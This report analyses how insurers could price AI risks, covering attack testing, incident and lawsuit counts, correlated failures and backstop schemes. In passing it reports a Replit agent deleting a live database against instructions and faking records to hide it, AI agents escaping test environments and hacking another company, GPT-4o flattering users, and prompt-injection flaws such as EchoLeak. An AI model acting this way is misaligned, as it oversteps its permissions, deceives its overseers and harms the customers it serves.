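Checking whether scores predict claims will also take more customers than today's AI insurers are likely to have. Suppose 1,000 customers with good scores each have a 1% chance of a claim per year, and 1,000 with bad scores each have a 2% chance. The scores would be very valuable, since they identify customers who cost twice as much. After a year, the insurer would expect ten claims from the first group and 20 from the second. But even if the scores had no predictive value, chance would produce a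 gap at least that large about one time in 15. A careful actuary would therefore want another year of data, and by then most of the customers would have changed models.

The insurer could speed this up by also counting near misses, meaning attacks that reached an agent but caused no loss. It might then have hundreds of events to compare instead of 30. With these it could test whether scores predict successful attacks in real use, which is most of what it needs to know, but it still wouldn't know how many of those attacks lead to claims.

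### The minimum set of measurements

No existing standard lists what to measure. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models and were written for narrow systems. The results above suggest that an underwriter, or an official asked to sign off on the risk, needs at least the following measurements.

| Measurement | How to report it |
|---|---|
| The system under test | Every model that may answer, including fallbacks, with its settings, tools, permissions and safeguards |
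| Success of an adaptive attacker | Per attempt and per scenario, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with the number of scenarios |
| Effect of safeguards | The same attacks on the whole system, with safeguards on |
| Detection | How many attempts an attacker gets before someone notices and can stop them |
| Exposure | Untrusted messages, pages and files per year, and the known attacks among them |
| Cost of one success | The most data or money the system can reach, priced for this customer |
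| Shelf life | The test date, the attacker's version and the changes that require a new test |

Mistakes in the first row are easy to make. Gray Swan found that its earlier tests of some Claude models "without thinking" had run with thinking enabled, because a default setting had changed. Anyone who used those figures was relying on results for a different configuration.

Attack frequency will still be the least reliable estimate. An underwriter can work around this with a break-even calculation like the benefits agency's. Suppose a serious campaign by a persistent attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $100,000 per campaign, so if $100,000 of the premium is available for expected losses, one campaign a year uses it all. An official whose agency saves $300,000 a year by running the same system could tolerate up to three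 a year, if money were the only consideration. A security team that has monitored an organisation's email for years can probably judge whether the organisation faces closer to one campaign a decade or ten a year.

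## Whether loss records exist and stay valid

A security team can count the attacks on its own organisation, but few organisations suffer enough serious losses to estimate how often such losses happen. Insurers normally solve this by combining the records of thousands of customers. They have few such records for AI systems, and many of those are about models that suppliers have since replaced.

To price fire insurance, an actuary needs a defined event, the number of properties exposed, the cost of the losses, the safeguards in place and the causes. In an invented example, an insurer covers 20,000 shops, and 40 of them have a fire in one year, at an average cost of $150,000. The frequency is 0.2% and the expected loss is $300 per shop. If half the shops have sprinklers and had only ten of the fires, the insurer can charge them a third as much as the others. If a recalled heater caused 15 of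 the fires, the insurer can expect fewer fires next year.

Trout and colleagues propose nine kinds of information for a shared AI incident database, including the product version, the estimated loss, the root cause and the agent's logs. Their list, which they call preliminary, omits safeguards and the number of similar systems that ran without trouble, though existing sources have larger gaps.

| Source | Event | Systems exposed | Cost | Safeguards | Cause |
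|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident databases | Yes, mostly from news stories | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Cyber breach databases | Yes, mainly thefts of personal data | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Broad type, seldom AI's role |
| Court filings | As the plaintiff alleges it | No | The sum claimed, while settlements are often secret | In dispute | In dispute |
| Insurers' claims | Yes, as the policy defines it | Policies, but seldom AI systems | Yes, for the insured part | Often missing | Often missing |

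Breach databases cover thefts of personal data best because US state laws made companies report them. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that this is why most early cyber policies covered little else. They add that if an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Insurers' own claims records have the best cost figures, but the lawyers who manage incidents often keep details of the safeguards and the cause out of the file.

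### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports and submissions, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles automatically, is far larger, and the OECD website listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives the monitor's monthly count as 435 at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

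Neither total measures security losses. For example, one OECD entry from November concerns shopping scams that use AI-generated influencers, which harm shoppers but involve no attack on a company's AI system.

Growth in these databases also depends on where people look for incidents. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. The 36% rise in the last period may partly reflect deliberate searches of Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed, which Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup*. The latest batch includes a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton also warns that the delay between an event and its entry varies considerably. Editors revise past years as they find older cases, so even the 2024 total isn't final.

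The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the same database by risk type and severity. This makes the entries easier to compare, but the models can't supply a cost that the original news story left out.

### The claim about cyber controls

Insurers and security vendors have begun to quote an estimate from such databases that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. It comes from Erin Kenneally, who runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk. Kenneally told the trade site Cyber Insurance News that the analysis covered 357 publicly reported incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. For each one, Kenneally judged whether a standard control, such as multi-factor authentication or timely patching, would have prevented or materially reduced the harm. No such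 control applied in 329 cases, and one would have helped partly in the other 28.

The 92% figure depends mostly on what the databases contain. One of Kenneally's examples is a fabricated legal citation, which no password check could prevent. If, to use an invented split, 300 of the 357 incidents were of this kind and only 57 were attacks on computer systems, controls would have helped in 28 of the 57 attacks, or about half. An underwriter of AI security needs the rate for attacks alone, which the 92% doesn't provide. The coding also rests on the judgement of someone whose company benefits if underwriters decide they need new evidence.

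Kenneally is right that multi-factor authentication can't show whether an authorised agent's decision is good. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2025) writes that incident databases offer qualitative insight but too little data for traditional actuarial modelling.

### One incident, field by field

In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live production database. Trout and colleagues report that the agent had been told not to make any changes, and that it then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. This is one of the best-known failures of an AI agent, and both they and Kenneally use it as an example, but their accounts don't answer most of the questions an actuary would ask.

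| Field | What the two accounts provide | What an actuary still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent deleted live data despite a freeze | A rule on whether the deletion and the faked records are one event or two |
| Systems exposed | Nothing | The number of Replit agents able to change a live database |
| Cost | Nothing | The bill for restoring data, lost business and any compensation |
| Safeguards | An instruction to change nothing | Whether permissions, approvals or backups limited the agent |
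| Cause | "Alignment failure", in the classification by Trout and colleagues | The model version, and whether the model, Replit's product or the customer's settings were at fault |

The missing fields matter more than the ones the accounts fill. If 10,000 agents had similar access for a year and the deletion cost $200,000, this one event would imply an expected loss of $20 per agent. If a million agents had similar access and the customer restored a backup for $2,000, the expected loss would be a fifth of a cent per agent. These numbers are invented, but the two accounts don't rule out either case.

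The cause is also open to argument. "Alignment failure" means that the agent pursued something other than what its user wanted. An engineer could just as reasonably blame whoever let the agent delete live data with only a written instruction to prevent it. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model would need to settle the cause before paying.

Replit could probably supply the number of agents and the model version, and the customer could supply the cost. Neither has much reason to give this information to an insurer, and a news reporter would seldom ask how many agents there were.

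### Are incidents becoming rarer per unit of use?

AIUC's analysts tried to compensate for the missing exposure figures by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of AI use. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew roughly 100% a year and AI use roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period.

They built two indices, dividing each data series by its own 2023 value where one existed and then averaging the results.

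The incident index has four parts: entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI, a combined series of OpenAI's content-moderation figures, a similar one for Anthropic that includes banned accounts, and lawsuits. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. The analysts gave the spending series double weight because most of the others measure consumer use.

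By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times its 2023 level. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore 0.196 times its 2023 level, a fall of about 80%. When the analysts left out one or two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 variations. With one series removed, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%.

This shows that no single series produced the result, but it can't correct an error that most of them share. Newspapers and courts are unlikely to handle 19 times as many AI incidents just because people use AI 19 times as much. If they noticed one incident in 20 in 2023 and one in 100 in 2025, recorded incidents per unit of use would fall by 80% even if AI systems were as unreliable as before. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the extra attention AI now gets.

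They call the indices fragile for other reasons too. The indices have only three yearly data points, and some series have no figure for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harm with blocked attempts and accusations that no court has tested. Much of it also has little to do with security losses. A report of child abuse material to the US authorities, which counts towards both companies' series, is not evidence of how often an email assistant leaks files.

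The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement than the full index, which fell by an average of about 56% a year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some real improvement, but that possibility is a reason to distrust the series whether it rises or falls.

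Even if the 80% is correct, an insurer's claims could still rise. The number of incidents nearly quadrupled, so an insurer that kept each customer's premium fixed would have faced far more claims for the same income. This is another reason to charge by usage, as the pricing formula from Trout and colleagues does.

### The largest losses

The cost of the worst incidents appears to be rising. In 2022, a typical incident was a chatbot inventing an airline's refund policy. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had caused it to lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect some recent lawsuits over deaths to settle for millions or tens of millions each. They attribute the rise to agents doing more consequential work and to capabilities improving faster than reliability.

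These are selected cases, and a claim may not result in a payment. The largest known loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the incidents don't become more dangerous. If one incident in 1,000 costs $50 million and the rest cost $10,000, a record of 200 incidents has an 18% chance of containing at least one of the expensive ones, while a record of 800 has a 55% chance.

The same example shows why short records are risky for insurers. The true average cost is about $60,000, but an insurer whose record of 200 incidents includes no disaster would estimate it at $10,000 and charge a sixth of what it should.

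If incidents per unit of use did fall by 80%, the average cost of an incident would have to rise fivefold for losses per unit of use to stay the same. The public records rarely include costs, so they can't show whether this happened.

### Counting lawsuits

Court filings have dates and named parties, so they look more reliable than news reports. The best-known figure on filings is the 978% rise from 2021 to 2025 that insurers cite. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), it appeared in a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo.

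The 978% growth figure has become less precise as others repeated it. CSIS applies it to the cumulative number of lawsuits, while a trade article titled *Gallagher Re* applies it to filings and gives a total of just over 700 from 2020 to 2025. Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) gives a different starting year, probably a misprint. If the growth is in the cumulative total, the 137% rise reported for the last year implies about 295 lawsuits by the end of 2024 and roughly 400 more in 2025.

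Other counts for 2025 are very different. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 lawsuits by US consumers that year, more than the Gallagher Re total for six years. The consultancy J.S. Held (2026) had tracked only 426 AI cases in total by the end of June 2026. Ocean Tomo, part of the same group, counted 84 new cases in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) summarises a count of federal district court cases that was published on the legal site JD Supra.

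| Count | New cases in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo and Gallagher Re | About 400, if growth is cumulative | Just over 700, 2020–2025 |
| Figure cited by Trout and colleagues | About 800 | Not given |
| J.S. Held and Ocean Tomo | 84 | 426 by June 2026 |
| JD Supra's federal cases | 94 | 168 by early 2026 |

The definition of an AI lawsuit explains much of the gap. For its own litigation series, AIUC started with 415 entries from a George Washington University database and deleted four duplicates. It then kept only cases with tags such as "chatbot" or with words such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" in their descriptions. That left 217 cases, 173 of them from 2023 to 2025. A definition that also covered lawsuits over self-driving cars or facial recognition would have kept many of the cases AIUC dropped.

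Forecasts based on these counts also need checking. J.S. Held recorded 73 new cases in the first half of 2026 and said the year was on pace to more than double 2025's total. At that rate, 2026 would end with 146 cases, about 74% more than 2025, so the forecast holds only if filings rise further in the second half.

None of the counts measures security losses. If a criminal steals customer records through an AI assistant, the victims' lawyers may file an ordinary data-breach case. IAPP's *Understanding emerging digital litigation trends in the US* quotes a lawyer who said that more than 3,000 data-breach class actions were filed in 2025. If a few dozen of those began with a prompt injection, they would be easy to overlook.

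### How quickly records go out of date

An insurer that collects good records still has to decide how far back to look. Suppose it receives ten claims a month. Five years of data give it 600 claims, and the 95% margin of error on its estimated claim frequency is about 8%. If a new model every six months makes older claims irrelevant, it has only 60 claims and a margin of about 25%. At one claim a month, the same six months give it six claims and a margin of about 80%.

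These margins are based on the assumption that the insurer hears about losses immediately. Jones (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*, reports that when AI companies' agents broke out of test environments, the companies often disclosed it only weeks or months later, in some cases after independent researchers had found out. Lawsuits often take years to resolve. If a claim takes six months to reach the insurer and the supplier replaces its model after six months, the first claims about that model arrive just as its replacement does.

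Some old loss records are still useful because the cost of a failure changes more slowly than its frequency. A customer's habit of giving agents too much access may also continue across several models.

Detailed logs could keep loss records useful after the model changes. An insurer with the full logs of 50 past failures could recreate each situation and run the new model through it. If the new model failed in ten, the insurer would know that it handles those situations better. But that wouldn't justify an 80% cut in the estimated frequency of failures, because the insurer chose those situations for the old model's failures. Some of those failures were partly chance, so even the old model might pass a few on a second attempt. The new model may also fail in situations that the old one handled well.

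Attackers also change their methods, as cyber insurers learned from ransomware. A record of failed prompt injections against last year's assistant may therefore be of little use for predicting attacks on this year's.

### Mandatory reporting

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments should make companies report AI incidents instead of expecting insurers to collect the data. A 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, provides for mandatory reporting of serious cyber incidents in critical industries such as energy. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected this requirement to take effect in 2026, and thought it could have done so twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't relied on the private sector. CIRCIA may cover an attack on a power company's AI agent, but it wasn't written for an agent that deletes a small firm's database by mistake.

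US federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. It caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome the law as a source of data on incidents and on which safeguards work. But it applies to large developers, so it would provide little data on ordinary losses at the thousands of companies that use their models.

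When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test was "only one of 80 known incidents". That number comes from one side in a lawsuit, and the public doesn't know what counted as an incident, how many tests OpenAI ran, or what the other 79 incidents cost. An actuary would need all three facts to use the number. OpenAI published a framework in September for disclosing such events and has promised to lean towards transparency when their significance is uncertain, but it still decides what to publish.

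The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Trout and colleagues point out that much of this information will go only to regulators. Reports about high-risk systems will probably be scarce until the postponed rules take effect. Even a complete set of reports would omit most commercial losses, because the Act focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights.

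### A confidential database

Companies are reluctant to report near misses that could embarrass them. To address this in aviation, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects the identity of people who report. CSIS wants NIST to build an AI version, and considers it the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on. Trout and colleagues suggest that the AI version accept reports from individual employees as well as from companies and insurers.

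Such a database could reveal new kinds of failure early. For example, an engineer might report an incident that would not appear in a claims file, such as a permission setting stopping an agent from deleting live data.

Voluntary reports can't show how often losses occur, although CSIS argues that the database would supply the missing data on both their frequency and their cost. If reports of prompt injection double, attacks may have doubled, or a well-known company may have told its staff to start reporting. Removing names also makes it harder to match a report to the eventual cost of the incident, or to spot two reports of the same event.

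### Pooled claims

Insurers could instead combine their records. Major cyber insurers formed a company called CyberAcuView in 2021 to analyse their data jointly, and some large brokers have begun similar work on AI. Trout and colleagues say that US competition law doesn't stop insurers from pooling claims data, because a federal statute exempts it. Rivalry between insurers is the main obstacle. They also think AI data should be easier to share than cyber data, because a rate of false answers doesn't help attackers or identify anyone. This reasoning applies less to security incidents, because attackers could copy a successful prompt injection from a shared log.

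Pooled claims would be the best source on costs, and insurers know how many policies they have sold. But the pool would contain only insured losses that customers noticed and claimed for. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers 28% of losses in the average breach at companies with cyber cover, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Insurers would also have to label claims consistently. CMS, an international law firm, cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said a client had an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. That suggests such losses are already reaching insurers, but two respondents may have reported the same loss, and the figure doesn't show how many clients had none.

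None of these schemes would count the agents that worked without trouble. Foundation model providers and companies such as Replit have much of that information in their usage logs. If they published a monthly count of the agents able to change live databases, an insurer that knew of 20 deletions could at least tell whether they occurred among 20,000 agents or 20 million.

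## Whether many insured systems can fail at once, and who would pay

An insurer that knew how many agents were running could estimate how often they fail, but it would also need to know whether they might all fail in the same week, because thousands of its customers may be using the same model. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

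### How many businesses rely on the same models

Trout and colleagues write that three foundation model providers account for over 80% of deployments, citing a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. For that survey, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) asked about 500 US decision-makers what share of their AI work used each model. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and checked the results against published financial figures. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

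These shares approximate spending, not the number of deployments. A bank that spends $10 million on models counts as much as 1,000 firms that spend $10,000 each, but an insurer may have sold policies to all 1,001. Tully and colleagues also found that companies buy 76% of their AI applications ready-made. A firm that buys a scheduling assistant may not know whose model is inside it, so an insurer can't reliably measure its exposure by asking customers.

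Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, the company it ranks first (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025). A rival survey by Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*), puts OpenAI first with about 56% of spending (a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The 100 executives it polled at large companies expected OpenAI to take 53% of their 2026 spending and Anthropic and Google 18% each, for a total of 89%. The combined share matters more to an insurer than which company leads, and the two investors' figures for it are almost identical.

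### Four ways for losses to spread

| Cause | What customers would claim for | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A provider outage | Lost business while agents are down | A backup model from another provider |
| A flawed update | Wrong answers and actions, which may go unnoticed | Withdrawing the update |
| One attack that works on every product built on a model | Stolen data or money | A central fix, and limits on what each agent can reach |
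| Agents that pass on each other's errors | Bad decisions at several companies | Checks between companies, which are still rare |

An outage is the easiest of these to handle. Trout and colleagues say that model providers aren't yet as reliable as the big cloud companies, but that most application developers have a backup ready from another provider. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Many cyber policies also pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, which rules out claims for short outages.

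Backups work less well if everybody needs them at once. Suppose Anthropic's models go down and all its business customers switch to OpenAI and Google. If Menlo's spending shares are a fair guide to traffic, those two would have to handle 83% more business traffic (40 ÷ 48), which could slow or crash their services too. Their total traffic would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also serve consumers. The providers also share suppliers, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

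A government can cut off access to a model, with effects similar to an outage. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a *New York Times* report that Trout and colleagues cite. A customer abroad would have had to switch models at short notice, and an insurance policy that covers only technical failures might not pay for the switch.

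A flawed update is harder to notice. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later because the model flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions. A similar change to the model behind thousands of customer-service agents might make all of them more likely to grant refunds. A backup wouldn't help until someone noticed the problem.

The best-known flawed update involved ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. One study, which Trout and colleagues cite, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. In the average breach at companies with cyber policies, insurance covers 28% of the loss. At that rate, insurers would have paid about $1.5 billion. Even the full $5.4 billion is a little over a third of the nearly $15 billion that cyber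 insurers worldwide collect in a year. The incident shows that one supplier's mistake can hit thousands of companies at once, but it doesn't show that such a mistake would bankrupt insurers.

A faulty model update could do more or less damage than the CrowdStrike outage. The provider of a hosted model can restore the old version for every customer at once, without anyone having to repair individual computers. But a model that gives wrong answers keeps running and causing losses until someone notices, whereas a crashed computer stops working and is obvious. Restoring the old version also doesn't reverse payments that agents have already made.

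Researchers have found several flaws that would let one attack work on many customers. EchoLeak exposed every Copilot customer that used the affected service. Another flaw could have leaked customer data from any AI agent on Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another. None of these attacks has yet caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues point out that developers replace much of the technology every few months, which removes some flaws before criminals find them.

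CSIS quotes William Altman of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, as saying that the cost of a ransomware team used to limit how many attacks were worth running. If AI agents can do most of the team's work, a gang that discovers a vulnerability like EchoLeak could use it against thousands of companies before the supplier fixes it.

There is much less evidence about agents that spread each other's errors. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then became overconfident because they took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently. A more dangerous case would be agents at different companies reacting to each other's trades or orders, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full time. Nobody can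 yet say how often these failures would happen or what they would cost.

A court ruling can also raise claims across an insurer's whole portfolio without any system failing. US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed the law in ways insurers hadn't predicted.

### The spread that pooling can't remove

Pooling works because independent losses average out. Xu and colleagues, whose pricing method uses agents' logs, also wrote a simple formula for what happens when some losses aren't independent:

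loss = (1 − Z) × ordinary loss + Z × loss from a shared failure

*Z* is 1 in a year with a shared failure and 0 in any other year, and it has the same value for every policyholder. Call the chance of a shared failure *q*. Suppose that *q* is 2%, that a shared failure costs each policyholder $500,000, and that the average loss in other years is $10,000. (These figures are invented.) The expected loss per policy is

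0.98 × $10,000 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $19,800

As the insurer sells more policies, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy falls, but never below

√(q × (1 − q)) × ($500,000 − $10,000) = 0.14 × $490,000 = $68,600

The table adds independent losses with a standard deviation of $100,000 per policy.

| Policies sold | Spread without shared failures | Spread with shared failures |
|---|---|---|
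| 1 | $100,000 | $121,300 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $69,300 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $68,600 |

Selling the first 100 policies helps, and selling the next 9,900 makes almost no difference.

An insurer with 10,000 policies faces claims of about $100 million in an ordinary year and $5 billion in a year with a shared failure. If it adds a 40% loading to the expected loss, it charges $27,720 per policy and collects $277 million. It has $177 million left before expenses in an ordinary year, but is $4.7 billion short in a year with a shared failure. It would need 27 ordinary years to save the $4.7 billion, and there is about a 42% chance that a shared failure will happen in that time.

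The insurer therefore needs other people's capital from the start. The EU's one-in-200-year standard would require it to be able to pay for an event this likely. If shareholders expect 8% a year on the capital behind each policy, the premium has to be about $55,400 before expenses, nearly three times the expected loss. Of that premium, $35,600 is the shareholders' return.

Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that a premium high enough to cover the worst shared loss would exceed what customers would plausibly pay. This conclusion is probably too pessimistic for moderate failures, because large reinsurers also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which are largely unrelated to AI failures. The same capital can therefore back all three risks, and each customer pays for only part of it.

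Customers also don't all use the same provider. If providers fail independently and an insurer's customers are divided according to Menlo's shares, the $68,600 spread falls to about $36,000. With the 2026 shares from Andreessen Horowitz's survey, it falls to about $40,000. Whichever survey is right, an insurer can cut the spread by more than 40% by making sure its customers use a typical mix of providers. But there is no reduction if an attack works against every provider's models.

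### Catastrophe models for AI

Insurers estimate hurricane losses with catastrophe models. A modeller defines thousands of possible storms, gives each a yearly probability, works out which insured buildings it would damage, and applies the deductibles and limits in their policies. This produces a list of possible losses and their probabilities, which the insurer can use to find, for example, the loss to expect once in 100 years.

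An AI version might start with three events (again with invented figures):

| Event | Yearly chance | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day outage at one provider | 5% | $200 million |
| Flawed update | 2% | $1 billion |
| Attack that works on every product built on a model | 0.5% | $5 billion |

The one-in-100-year loss here is $1 billion, because the chance of anything worse is below 1%. If the modeller raises the chance of the attack from 0.5% to 1.5%, the one-in-100-year loss becomes $5 billion. The insurer would then need five times as much money, although no loss records could confirm or rule out the higher estimate.

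Such models barely exist. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues, who include an employee of the risk modeller Moody's, were still urging modelling firms to start building them. They want each scenario to include a definition of the event, a probable maximum loss, and the ways losses would spread. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already published detailed scenarios for computer attacks, and cyber insurers have modelled failures of large cloud companies for years. A model of an AI provider's outage could reuse much of that work, since both kinds of outage stop customers from working for hours or days.

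Modelling the other events requires information that nobody systematically collects, such as what share of agents use the same tools and data sources, and which agents at different companies deal with each other. Leung and colleagues also point out that when a machine-learning model starts to give false answers to certain questions, there is no measure of severity comparable to a hurricane's wind speed, which helps modellers predict the damage.

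Government could prompt some of this work cheaply. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, a Treasury office asks insurers every year to model a particular attack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the office choose an attack involving AI.

### Who would pay for a shared failure

The table compares six arrangements. Only the exclusion and the sub-limit are already common for AI risks.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Up to what sum | Effect on how careful people are |
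|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for provider failures | The customer | The whole loss | Customers have a reason to arrange backups |
| Sub-limit | The insurer, after any deductible | A set sum per customer | Much the same, since customers bear the rest |
| Catastrophe bond | The insurer, then investors | The money investors put in | Little effect, as customers can't cause the payout |
| Mutual owned by AI developers | The mutual, with its members' money | What the members contribute | Members have a reason to inspect one another |
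| Nuclear model | Private insurers, then the industry | About $500 million, then about $13 billion, before the government pays | Companies share the cost of a bad operator, but a cap on liability weakens the effect |
| Terrorism model | Insurers, then mainly the government | $100 billion a year in total | Insurers have less reason to control the risk |

Trout and colleagues recommend excluding provider failures from coverage. This protects the insurer completely and gives customers a reason to pay for a second provider. But customers can't make a provider more careful, so they bear a risk they don't control.

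A sub-limit caps what the insurer pays each customer for a shared failure and leaves the rest of the loss with the customer. If the insurer in the earlier example sets a sub-limit of $50,000, its expected loss falls from $19,800 to $10,800 and the spread it can't remove falls from $68,600 to $5,600. It could sell that policy at an ordinary price, but each customer would have to cover the other $450,000. High limits protect the insurer much less. If 1,000 customers each had AIUC's top limit of $50 million and a shared failure led them all to claim the maximum, their insurers would owe $50 billion. An insurer can prevent this by also capping its total payment for any one event, though each customer would then receive less when many claimed together.

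A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors pay into a trust and receive high interest. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims; otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the trust holds the money from the start, the insurer doesn't depend on investors being able to pay later, but this makes the cover expensive. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

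Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger. A bond that pays when a provider's service is down for 24 hours would pay nothing for a week of false answers, yet it might pay in full for a public holiday outage that cost customers almost nothing. A trigger based on actual claims would match losses more closely, but investors would then have to trust how the insurer chooses customers and handles claims.

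In a mutual insurer, AI developers would insure and inspect one another, as nuclear operators have done since Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues think an AI mutual could also fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

Members of an AI mutual would find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear operators do. A nuclear operator gives away little by showing a rival its maintenance procedures, but an AI developer would reveal research secrets like those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Independent inspectors who report only a verdict to members might avoid this problem, but members would then have to pay for risks they can't examine. A mutual would also have few members to share the losses.

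That problem affects the nuclear model as well. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers pay about the first $500 million after a reactor accident, the industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Split across roughly 100 US reactors, the industry's portion is about $130 million per reactor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google split $13 billion in proportion to Menlo's market-share figures, Anthropic would owe $5.9 billion.

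CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered scheme for AI. It credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch in which about $500 million of private cover is used first, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government's share. These sums are close to the nuclear ones, and CSIS considers them less important than using private money first. It also identifies a weakness in the comparison. Reactors have known locations and a single regulator, and an accident happens in one place. An AI failure could produce losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator, so a law would have to define which failures count, how large the total must be, and who decides. Otherwise, insurers and the government could spend years in court over whether the scheme applied.

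Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, rejects the nuclear model for AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that capping liability makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. A company has no financial reason to reduce losses above its cap. He would instead make developers pay punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) after small incidents that could easily have been catastrophic.

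How well Weil's proposal works depends on how many such near misses there are. Weil calculates that punitive damages could account for a harm 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there were ten. A fast attack on every product built on an AI model might give little warning. The money guaranteed under the nuclear model would therefore be more useful to the victims, while Weil's proposal would do more to discourage developers from taking the risk.

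The terrorism programme puts less of the burden on industry. Under the 2019 renewal of the law, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to the overall limit. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. It already applies to cyberattacks that the government certifies as terrorism, but it would not cover a flawed update or most theft for profit.

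### Should governments commit themselves in advance?

The case for deciding now rests on what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism, some builders and airlines could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and projects stopped until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster could have the same effect, and estimate that one causing $100 billion of direct damage might cost the US economy several trillion dollars.

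Their own figures for 2001 suggest a smaller multiple. In 2026 dollars, they put the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total economic loss at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. A loss of several trillion dollars would be at least 20 times the direct damage. They base the larger estimate on scenarios for cyber catastrophes, not on an AI model. They also attribute most of the losses after 2001 to consumer fear, and the withdrawal of insurance was only one cause.

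Private insurers may manage without a backstop for longer than this debate suggests. Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. A repeat of the CrowdStrike outage would fall well below that. Leung and colleagues expect contract terms, backup providers and companies' own insurance funds to come first, and a government scheme last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

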